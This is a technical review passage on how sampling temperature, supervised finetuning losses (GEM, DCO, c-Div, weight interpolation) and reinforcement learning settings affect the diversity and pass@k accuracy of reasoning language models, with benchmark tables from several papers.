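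If different problems have different best temperatures, dividing the attempts among several temperatures might work better than using one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) argues that it does. The paper tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, sampling 1,024 answers per problem at each temperature above 0. On average, the share of problems solved at one or more temperatures was 7.3 percentage points higher than the share solved at T = 0.6 alone.

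Much of that gain could come from sampling twelve times as many answers. In a fairer test, Qwen3-4B made 13,312 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at T = 0.7. The extra attempts produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and found that all of them were guesses. Mixing temperatures still scored 6.7 points higher (two problems), half the 13.3-point gain the same model showed on AIME 2025 in the main comparison.

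Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at certain temperatures. In one of their examples, the model had to find how many zeros a trigonometric function has. It succeeded in two of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. The difference could easily be chance, since a model with a true success rate of 0.2% would fail all 1,024 attempts about 13% of the time. The run with 13,312 attempts is better evidence of a real difference, but it covers one model and one small benchmark.

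Part of the advantage may also come simply from using higher temperatures, since T = 0.6 is below the best temperature for 1,024 attempts in every row of the table above. Wu and colleagues found that the high temperatures in their mix were the most useful. When they added temperatures starting with the highest, they needed fewer to solve everything the full set had solved, and they eventually dropped 0.1 to 0.3.

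Orly and colleagues compared mixed and single temperatures with the same total number of attempts. They calculated the best way to divide the attempts among temperatures, then tested this mix on held-out questions. For any single temperature kept fixed throughout, the mix did about 10% better at some number of attempts. But when they chose the best single temperature for each number of attempts, the advantage nearly vanished. On LiveCodeBench, with up to 512 attempts, the mix was never ahead by more than about one percentage point.

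With 256 attempts, Mistral solved 75.9% of the programming questions when the attempts were spread evenly across temperatures, compared with 82.2% when all were sampled at T = 0.9. This comparison puts the even spread at a greater disadvantage than the one by Wu and colleagues, because it includes temperatures up to T = 2.0, where Mistral solves almost nothing.

Mixing gains so little partly because it leaves fewer attempts at each temperature. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 10% at their own best temperature and close to zero at the other's, while a temperature in between gives 6% on both. With 20 attempts, an even split solves each problem 65% of the time, compared with 71% if every attempt uses the intermediate temperature. Splitting is better only if the success rate at the intermediate temperature is less than about half the best rate. In the data, most problems of similar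 difficulty shared a temperature at which each kept at least half of its best success rate, although this became less common as problems got harder.

A problem's difficulty also limits the gain. Raising the success rate by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, adds 7 points to pass@10, from 65% to 72%. The same relative increase adds almost nothing for a problem solved half the time, which ten attempts nearly always solve anyway, or for one solved once in 1,000 attempts. The choice of temperature therefore depends mostly on problems whose difficulty matches the number of attempts, and one temperature can suit most of them.

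For the same reason, a temperature chosen on one set of questions should often work on an easier or harder set. Orly and colleagues tested this by randomly changing how much each question counted before choosing a temperature. Even after large changes, about 90% of the choices lowered pass@k by less than a tenth of its original value. The choice was less reliable with only four attempts. Under the most extreme changes, the loss stayed below a tenth 70% of the time for Mistral and 56% for Qwen3-0.6B on LiveCodeBench.

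Wu and colleagues also used mixed temperatures to challenge the value of reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with further reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B solved slightly fewer problems than Polaris at any single temperature. When the researchers combined its answers from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, it solved 27 of the 30 problems, as many as Polaris did. But they sampled Polaris only at T = 1.4, so Qwen3-4B had many more attempts. Qwen3-4B had also already been finetuned, so the result doesn't show what a model trained only on text prediction could do.

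### Majority vote and finetuned models

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) studied majority vote on 200 MATH problems and automatic checking on 100 short Python tasks from MBPP, with 13 models for each. As temperature increased, accuracy rose to one peak and then declined. The best temperature was generally higher when more answers were sampled, but the best range changed little beyond 32 samples.

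Models finetuned for the task stayed near their best accuracy at higher temperatures than the other models did. The table gives the temperature range in which majority vote over 128 samples stayed within two points of its best accuracy on MATH. Llemma is a model trained on mathematical text.

| Model family | Before finetuning | Tuned to follow instructions | Finetuned on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
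| Mistral 7B | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.3–0.7 | not tested | 0.7–1.5 |

Du and colleagues link this to the model's certainty. Models with lower next-token entropy on the task tended to have a higher best temperature, with a correlation of −0.90 between the two on MATH and −0.78 on MBPP. This is expected from the softmax formula, and it suggests that a collapsed model can often be sampled at a higher temperature than its base model before it starts making many more mistakes. The comparison has two weaknesses. A top-k filter kept only the 20 most likely tokens on MATH, which limits the errors that high temperatures cause, and the general models saw worked examples in the prompt while the task-finetuned ones didn't.

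For the same 13 models on MATH, the midpoint of the best temperature range averaged 0.68 for majority vote and 0.78 for choosing the best of N answers. A good checker can pick out the right answer even if it appears only once, but a majority vote selects it only if it is the most common answer.

Du and colleagues also propose TURN, a method for choosing a temperature without knowing any correct answers. As temperature rises, average next-token entropy increases slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp increase comes from the model's own errors, since each odd token makes the next prediction less certain. Entropy stays low if the model has to follow the text it would write at T = 0, so the flattening of the softmax doesn't explain the increase. TURN plots the logarithm of entropy against temperature and picks the temperature where the curve starts to bend upward, adding 0.1 when a checker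 will choose the answer.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each choice lost on average, compared with the best temperature for each model.

| Temperature | MATH, majority vote | MBPP, automatic checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Chosen by TURN | 0.3 | 0.5 |

TURN needs only about 40 sampled problems, but it improves on the best fixed temperature by half a point or less, which is at most one problem out of 100 or 200. More importantly, temperatures of 0.3 and below lose much of the benefit of repeated sampling.

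### Choosing a temperature

When only one answer is sampled, the developer's recommended temperature is a sensible choice, because accuracy usually changes little at temperatures below 1 and a temperature of 0 can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself.

For a majority vote, Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models finetuned on the task.

When a test suite or proof checker can pick out a correct answer, the programming results support temperatures of about 0.7 to 1.3 with 16 or more attempts. A reliable checker also saves computing power by letting sampling stop as soon as one answer passes. Without a checker, Wu and colleagues stop sampling once the answers agree within and across temperatures. This reduced the computation needed to sample at several temperatures by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model, and scores in mathematics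 and programming barely fell. On Hi-ToM, however, it lowered one model's score from 55% to 42%.

Someone with a set of solved problems can do better than these ranges by testing a few temperatures on them. The test should use the planned filter and number of attempts, because the temperature with the best pass@1 can be a poor choice for pass@100. Checking the choice on a second set of problems guards against picking a temperature that scored best by chance.

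Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its temperature freely, but commercial services don't always allow this for reasoning models. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 when it released o1-preview in 2024, and Anthropic didn't allow changes to it in the extended thinking mode it introduced for Claude in 2025. Developers can change these rules with each new model, so the only reliable source is the documentation for the specific model.

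## How can supervised finetuning be changed to keep reasoning varied?

Changes to supervised finetuning can preserve variety that would be hard to restore by raising the temperature. The change that needs the fewest resources is averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, which improved small models' results on both single and repeated attempts. Training on several correct solutions per problem also works well, if developers can find them. New loss functions have had mixed results, and some lower pass@1.

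### Early stopping and weight interpolation

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, as Cobbe and colleagues did. But pass@k often peaks before pass@1, so no single checkpoint is best for both.

Dang and colleagues avoided this choice with weight interpolation. Wortsman and colleagues had introduced the technique in 2022, under the name WiSE-FT, to help finetuned models cope with unfamiliar data. The original version averages a finetuned model with its pretrained starting point. Dang and colleagues instead average an early SFT checkpoint, w_0, with a late one, w_t:

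w = δ w_0 + (1 − δ) w_t

They usually set δ to 1/2, so each weight in the new model is halfway between its values in the early and late checkpoints. The new model is the same size as each checkpoint, so it takes no more compute to run.

The linear classifier from earlier shows how averaging weights can help. Its score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so averaging two sets of weights also averages their scores. Suppose a test has four inputs, and positive scores favor the right answer. By the end of training, the classifier is confidently right on three inputs and confidently wrong on the fourth.

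| | Early | Late | Average of the two | Late, at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each of three inputs | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Score on the fourth input | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average pass@1 | 56% | 78% | 81% | 71% |
| Average pass@10 | 99.9% | 93% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Averaging improves the score on the fourth input, where the early classifier does better, and keeps the other three scores high. A temperature of 4 helps just as much on the fourth input, but it also lowers the scores of the correct answers. These numbers show only that averaging can improve both measures. A language model's logits are not a linear function of its weights, so only experiments can show whether averaging works for language models.

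In a GSM8K experiment, Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of each later Gemma checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch. Pass@1 and pass@k then both rose throughout training, whereas pass@k had fallen without averaging. Averaging reduced both the mean error rate and the variance of success rates, which a higher temperature had not done.

On MATH500, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when there were many samples, and the gap widened as samples were added. This result is more useful than a gain in pass@k alone, because a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer without access to the correct one.

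The evidence from AIME 2024 is weaker. Dang and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from the third and fifth epochs of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts, and both pass@1 and pass@k improved. But the test has only 30 problems, and they picked the third epoch because pass@k on those same problems began to level off there.

Weight interpolation also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Dang and colleagues continued training with GRPO, using Gemma on GSM8K and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH. The interpolated models reached a higher pass@1 with less data than models that started from the last SFT checkpoint or from the earlier checkpoint with the best pass@4. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model samples. A late checkpoint rarely samples a correct answer to the problems it gets wrong, while an early checkpoint is less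 accurate overall.

Dang and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work. Zhou and Li's success with averaging only some late layers is related evidence, but they used a 3-billion-parameter model and checkpoints from reinforcement learning.

### Losses that change the push toward an example

Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of an example answer even when the model already strongly prefers it. Three proposed losses change how strongly training raises that probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes GEM. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) proposes direct coverage optimization (DCO). Verine and colleagues proposed c-Div as one of several losses meant to increase recall.

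The table shows how strongly training pushes up the logit of "4 + 6" in the earlier pen problem, where the training example opens with "4 + 6" and the only alternative is "4 × 3". The opening is treated as the whole answer.

| Probability of "4 + 6" | Ordinary loss | GEM, β = 0.7 | DCO, N = 4 | c-Div, α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 2.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
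| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |

GEM and DCO weaken the push toward a training example once the model already gives it a high probability, DCO much more sharply than GEM. C-Div hardly changes the push at high probabilities but greatly strengthens it at low ones.

### GEM and its relation to temperature

GEM also changes which tokens lose probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the training example uses the third. The ordinary loss changes their logits by −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. GEM first sharpens the distribution, as sampling at a temperature of β would, and then computes the update from the sharpened probabilities. With β = 0.7, the changes are −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The least likely token, which might begin a rare but valid method, is reduced less than under the ordinary loss. As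 β approaches 0, only the most likely token loses probability, and the updates stop once the example's token becomes the most likely.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that a GEM update is identical to an ordinary update on the model's probabilities at temperature β. If both methods could fit the training distribution perfectly, a GEM model sampled at T = 1 would therefore behave exactly like an ordinary model sampled at T = 1/β (about 1.43 for β = 0.7), and GEM would have no advantage over changing the temperature. They point out that real finetuning stops well short of a perfect fit, so the two methods can still produce different models.

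Li and colleagues tested GEM by finetuning Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts with answers from other models. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, greedy decoding | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K, majority vote over 16 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
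| GSM8K, pass@16 | 88.8 | 91.1 |

GEM improved results when the model was given many attempts, with almost no loss in the quality of single answers. Average next-token entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.76. Li and colleagues report similar benefits in other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Training was about as fast as with the ordinary loss and needed roughly 2 GB of extra memory, in a setup that already used more than 100 GB.

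However, both models in the table answered at T = 0.6. Under the equivalence, the ordinary model's matching temperature would be about 0.86. A change of that size can noticeably improve results with many attempts, as it did for Mistral in the programming tests by Orly and colleagues. The table therefore doesn't show how much of GEM's advantage would remain if the ordinary model answered at its best temperature.

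A more obvious way to preserve variety is to add a bonus for high entropy to the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote sentences with stray code and fragments of other languages. The bonus can raise the probability of very unlikely tokens, most of which make no sense in context. GEM instead lowers the logits of every token except the one in the training example, and it lowers unlikely tokens less than likely ones.

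Klypa and Cherednichenko extend GEM with a loss called TOFU. TOFU multiplies each GEM update by a factor that is larger for tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so that rare patterns in the training data have more influence. They report that TOFU made answers more diverse and kept their quality high across several models.

### Limiting confidence to suit the number of attempts

DCO starts from the number of attempts, N, that the model will have after training. If p is the model's probability of giving the training answer, the loss is

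−ln( 1 − (1 − p)^N )

This is the ordinary loss applied to pass@N instead of to a single attempt. Its update equals the ordinary one multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / ( 1 − (1 − p)^N )

For N = 1, F is always 1. For N = 256, F is close to 1 for a very unlikely answer, 0.58 when p is 1/256, and 0.03 when p is 2%. At p = 2%, the model already has a better than 99% chance of giving the answer at least once in 256 attempts, so there is little reason to make it more likely.

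To demonstrate the problem, Chen and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model to answer MATH problems directly, without reasoning. Between the first and fourth epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. DCO greatly reduced the model's overconfidence, and pass@k was usually highest when the N used in training was close to k. Training with a large N lowered accuracy when the model had few attempts, so developers need to know roughly how many attempts users will make.

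The method is more complicated when the model writes a reasoning chain, because p is then the total probability of all the chains that reach the answer. Chen and colleagues estimated this total by sampling chains during training, which takes extra computation. The table shows the results on MATH, in percent.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, epoch 3 | 9.0 | 41.6 | 61.7 |
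| Ordinary loss, epoch 5 | 9.9 | 40.9 | 60.9 |
| DCO with N = 64, epoch 5 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 64.3 |

After five epochs, DCO gained 3.4 points at pass@64 but lost 2.1 at pass@1, about a fifth of the model's single-attempt accuracy. Early stopping would have achieved part of the pass@64 gain, since DCO's advantage over the ordinary model at epoch 3 is only 2.6 points. All these models failed more than 90% of single attempts, so the effect on an accurate reasoning model could be quite different.

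DCO protects a model's range of methods only indirectly, since it doesn't directly reward the model for having several. Once the model reaches the right answer often enough by any method, training mostly stops pushing it toward the method in the example.

Chen and colleagues also found that easy examples cause more of the damage. Late in the first epoch of direct-answer training, they calculated how a further step on new problems of each difficulty would affect pass@256. Steps on the easiest problems would have lowered pass@256. This resembles the overtraining seen in reinforcement learning.

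In theorem proving, a program checks every step, so Chen and colleagues could limit the model's confidence in each step separately. If training stops raising a step's probability at about 1/8, a proof with three such steps has a probability of about 1/512, and one with six steps about 1/260,000. A low limit on confidence therefore helps the model find unusual short proofs but makes long ones harder to find. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best single setting raised the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 37.4% to 39.5%.

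Five models, each with a different limit and one of them an ordinary model, together solved 43.6%. A single ordinary model given the same total number of attempts solved 39.5%. The five models evidently found different proofs, although five ordinary models from separate training runs might also have complemented one another.

### Training for recall and then lowering the temperature

Verine and colleagues train a model to cover more of the data, so that users can lower the temperature when they need more reliable answers. They tested three losses:

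- C-Div multiplies the ordinary update for each token by p^(1−α), where p is the token's probability and α is greater than 1. With α = 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% gets about six times the usual weight.
- TruncR trains only on the example texts that the model currently finds least likely.
- λ-PR ignores individual tokens whose probability already exceeds a cutoff.

C-Div is also closely related to temperature. If a token's true frequency in the data is P, the updates balance when P × p^(1−α) is proportional to p, so p is proportional to P^(1/α). A perfectly trained c-Div model would thus match the data's distribution at a temperature of α. As with GEM, any advantage over an ordinary model sampled at that temperature has to come from imperfect training.

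The table shows their results on the short Python programs in MathQA-Python. The Llama model had 8 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions. It was sampled at T = 0.5 because its output broke down at higher temperatures.

| Model | Loss | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B, T = 1 | Ordinary | 42.0 | 78.6 |
| Olmo 1B, T = 1 | C-Div | 30.1 | 76.2 |
| Olmo 1B, T = 1 | TruncR | 29.8 | 73.1 |
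| Olmo 1B, T = 1 | λ-PR | 6.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B, T = 0.5 | Ordinary | 8.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 8B, T = 0.5 | C-Div | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B, T = 0.5 | λ-PR | 8.3 | 50.4 |

All three losses raised Olmo's recall (pass@100 minus pass@1), but only because pass@1 fell further than pass@100. The ordinary model solved more problems both with one attempt and with 100. For Llama, by contrast, c-Div raised pass@100 by almost 4 points and lowered pass@1 by less than one point.

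Results for stories also differed between models. With λ-PR, Olmo's recall rose from 8.9% to 12.6% and its precision hardly changed. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, recall rose from 8.1% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 77.4% to 59.9%.

Some evidence suggests that temperature works better after this kind of training. In the multiplication task, where Verine and colleagues knew the exact reference distribution, models trained with a high α gave better combinations of precision and recall as the temperature varied. On MathQA-Python, the Llama model trained with c-Div reached 49% recall at T = 0.8, with a pass@1 of 8.7%. The ordinary model needed T = 1 to reach the same recall, and its pass@1 was 6.7%.

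The Olmo result is less persuasive. C-Div at T = 1 had slightly better precision and recall than the ordinary model at T = 1.6, but the ordinary model solved far more problems at T = 1 than at T = 1.6. Verine and colleagues also found that their losses were less stable in training than the ordinary loss.

### Several solutions to each problem

Developers can also keep the ordinary loss and change the training examples. Zhou and Li tested this on Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 8,000 problems, with one to eight solutions for each. They picked solutions from as many opening families as possible and used 12 templates to write them out as reasoning chains. The table shows the results on 135 other problems with 320 samples each. The last row is the late GRPO checkpoint, which started from the same model.

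| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.737 | 0.471 |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 0.221 | 0.806 | 0.551 |
| SFT, 4 solutions | 0.310 | 0.853 | 0.725 |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 0.293 | 0.836 | 0.766 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.268 |

Finetuning on eight solutions per problem instead of one raised coverage from 0.471 to 0.766 and more than doubled pass@1, so the added variety did not reduce accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the first four solutions. Another version with four solutions per problem reached 0.779 coverage, slightly more than with eight.

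Some of the increase may come from higher accuracy rather than more varied examples. The model trained on single solutions was right in only about 38 of its 320 attempts per problem, compared with about 94 for the model trained on eight. More correct attempts give a model more chances to find different solutions. But accuracy alone isn't enough, since the GRPO model was right about 137 times per problem and covered far fewer different solutions.

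The variety may not last through later training. Zhou and Li took a model trained on four solutions per problem, then trained it with GRPO for 500 steps. Over the last 100 steps, the average entropy of its responses was only 0.085 nats. This suggests that its responses had become less varied again, although entropy doesn't measure how many solutions the model could still find.

### When no program can list the solutions

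For most mathematics problems, developers would have to sample alternative solutions from existing models, preferably several dissimilar ones. They would then check the final answers and keep correct solutions that use different methods. Rewording the questions isn't a substitute, since Gemma's answers lost diversity even though Dang and colleagues had trained it on reworded problems.

Listing alternatives worked well in the tic-tac-toe experiments by Sha and colleagues. However, many mathematics problems have few alternatives to collect, and common diversity scores distinguish poorly between methods.

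Another option is to preserve the variety the base model has. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it well. During pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document, listing features such as its topic and the people in it. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, an annotation and an answer, but the loss counts only the answer's tokens. This trains the model to write an answer given an annotation, but doesn't directly train it on which annotation to choose. The finished model first writes an annotation, then an answer to match.

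In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. Even with the annotation left out of the loss, training on the answers can still affect which annotations the model chooses, because it changes the same weights. The result suggests that this effect was small.

The method's main drawback is that it requires annotated pretraining data, so developers can't apply it to an existing base model without further pretraining. Springer and colleagues tested it on stories and other open-ended prompts. For mathematics, an annotation might name a method, such as working backwards, but the model also has to select methods that suit the problem.

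Experiments with small models may not predict how larger ones behave. Springer and colleagues also found that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models usually wrote less varied ones. These released models also went through preference training, so SFT may not be the only cause. In the researchers' own SFT runs, adding more examples also reduced diversity. They suggest that the more closely a model fits a narrow training set, the more closely it reproduces that set's lack of variety.

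### Comparing the approaches

The table compares each approach with ordinary SFT. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. The row for several solutions compares eight solutions per problem with one.

| Approach | What it needs | Change in pass@1 | Change with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Saved checkpoints | Lower than at the end of training | Higher pass@k than at the end |
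| Weight interpolation | Two checkpoints from one run | Higher on GSM8K and AIME | 5–7% better on MATH500 with a vote or reward model |
| GEM | A new loss and slightly more memory | −0.1 on HumanEval | +7.0 at pass@100 |
| DCO | A planned number of attempts and extra sampling in training | −2.1 on MATH | +3.4 at pass@64 |
| C-Div | A new loss and a newly tuned temperature | −11.9 (Olmo), −0.6 (Llama) on MathQA-Python | −2.4 (Olmo), +3.8 (Llama) at pass@100 |
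| Several solutions | Different correct solutions to each problem | +17.3 on Countdown | +9.9 at pass@64 |
| Annotations | Annotated pretraining data | Not applicable to stories | 85% of the diversity gap closed on stories |

The approaches can't be ranked by the size of their gains, because the models and tasks differ too much. Weight interpolation is the easiest to try, because a developer who has saved an early checkpoint can use it without training again. The new losses require a new training run. GEM and c-Div both aim to flatten the model's probabilities, as a higher temperature does, so before adopting either, a developer should sample the ordinary model at several temperatures to see whether that achieves the same gain.

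## How can reinforcement learning be changed to keep reasoning varied?

Reinforcement learning preserves more variety when it stops training on problems the model already solves. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level, though pass@1 ended one to three points below the best alternative. Other changes make rollouts more random or reward unusual ones. They often raise accuracy or pass@k, but few experiments test whether the model still uses different methods to solve problems.

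### Hotter rollouts and hotter answers

Raising the sampling temperature after training leaves the model's logits unchanged, so users get more mistakes along with the rare methods. During reinforcement learning, a higher temperature changes which rollouts the model learns from. If a rollout opens with a rare method and reaches the right answer, the update raises that method's logit, and the model then uses it more often even at a normal temperature. Training can also make a valid method more likely than a mistake that used to rank above it, whereas temperature alone never changes the ranking.

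Sampling rollouts at a higher temperature doesn't always produce more correct solutions by rare methods, though. In the earlier example with 100 routine steps, raising T from 1 to 1.2 doubles the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes the rare opening, from 8% to 16%. But mistakes also become much more common, so the chance that the group includes a correct solution by the rare method falls slightly, from 7.0% to 6.1%.

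The effect also depends on how the software computes the update. If it uses probabilities at the rollout temperature, training shapes the model's behavior at that temperature, and sampling the finished model at a lower temperature makes its output less varied. For example, two openings that begin 70% and 30% of rollouts at T = 1.5 would begin 78% and 22% at T = 1. If the software updates the model as it behaves at T = 1, rollouts sampled at a higher temperature come from a different distribution than the one being trained. The standard correction multiplies each update by a ratio of the probabilities under the two distributions, and large ratios can make training unstable.

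### Comparisons of rollout temperatures

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares three rollout temperatures in one stage of the math training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent, averaged over 64 answers per problem on AIME and eight on LiveCodeBench.

| Rollout temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
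| Before this training | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The middle temperature, T = 0.85, did best, although its lead over T = 1.0 on AIME 2025 is negligible. Token entropy stayed below 0.2 at T = 0.6 and rose from 0.26 to 0.38 at T = 0.85. At T = 1.0 it fell from about 0.4 to 0.22, so starting with a higher temperature can leave the model less random. The developers suggest choosing a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. They suspect that T = 1.0 did worse because early rollouts received 3–4% less reward, which pushed the model toward safer answers.

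In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested higher temperatures on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and designed TAMPO, a method that adjusts the temperature during training. TAMPO calculates how likely each rollout would have been at ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, then favors temperatures that make successful rollouts likely and failed ones unlikely. This requires no extra rollouts. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, with all models answering at T = 1.

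| Rollout temperature | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1 | 57.8 |
| 0.9 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| 1.2 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
| 1.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| Chosen by TAMPO | 44.5 | 63.8 |

Scores at the fixed temperatures differ by about one point, so this is weak evidence that hotter rollouts preserve variety. TAMPO's lead is also uncertain, because its pass@1 ranged from 40.9 to 43.6 with other settings, and the table shows the setting that scored best on the same benchmarks. TAMPO initially favored temperatures around 1.3 and gradually lowered them, the opposite of the rising schedule.

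Another approach changes the temperature within each rollout. In *Let it Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) start at T = 1.2 and lower the temperature as the answer continues, because they expect randomness to be most useful early. After 100 training steps, their formula keeps T above 1 for roughly the first 96 tokens and, in small models, reaches 0.1 by about token 390. The high-temperature phase lengthens as training proceeds. In models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this schedule gave a higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The gain shrank over time in the smaller models, where correcting for the difference between the two distributions helped sustain training.

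The schedule fits the evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the openings of responses most, but it can't detect when the model chooses its method later in a response. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) instead picks a temperature for every token. The trained module described earlier does this too, but here the temperature choice is learned alongside the model during reinforcement learning.

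### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

An entropy bonus adds α times the model's entropy to the training objective. If two methods earn the same reward, the bonus favors using them equally often, so it counteracts the random drift described earlier. But as in supervised finetuning, it can make nonsensical tokens more likely.

The size of the entropy bonus is hard to set. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that setting the bonus's weight, α, to 0.001 or less had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't beat the other settings on accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

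DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier, lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster. Training usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep these updates small, PPO and GRPO stop rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1 + ε times its value when sampled. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO raises the upper limit, typically by using ε = 0.28. If a token's probability grew by the maximum in every batch, going from 1% to 50% would take 16 batches instead of 22.

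Looser clipping still requires the model to sample the rare token in a successful rollout. It also helps the model keep rare wording as much as rare solution methods.

### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that accuracy R and average token entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is an effective number of next tokens, the formula means that accuracy rises in a straight line as this number falls. When entropy reaches zero, the effective number is 1, and accuracy can't rise above b − a. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics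 and 1.9 in programming.

Removing mistakes also lowers entropy, so the relation between entropy and accuracy doesn't prove that models must lose useful variety to become accurate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other training setups show different patterns, and in the AceReason run at a temperature of 0.85, entropy and accuracy both rose.

They also derived which updates lower entropy. Rewarding a token that already has a high probability lowers it, and rewarding an unlikely token raises it. A few tokens have a very large effect: in the first step of one run, their measure of this effect averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the most extreme 0.02%. They therefore tried two ways of limiting updates on such tokens. Clip-Cov skips the update for a random selection of them, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to their probabilities.

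The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B in percent. The last column is a plain average of seven benchmarks, which differs slightly from the average printed in the paper.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.2 |
| Looser clipping | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 51.6 |

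Looser clipping gave most of the gain on AIME 2024 but lowered accuracy on MATH-500, and training with it eventually became unstable. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov gave more consistent gains, but only of two to three points in a 7-billion-parameter model. All these scores measure single-attempt accuracy, so they suggest that higher entropy during training can help a model learn, but they don't show that the finished model uses more methods.

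### Why token entropy says little about methods

A chain of reasoning may contain only one choice between methods but many choices of wording. In a chain of 500 tokens, an even choice between two methods adds 0.69 nats of entropy, or 0.0014 per token. Ten even choices between two synonyms add ten times as much.

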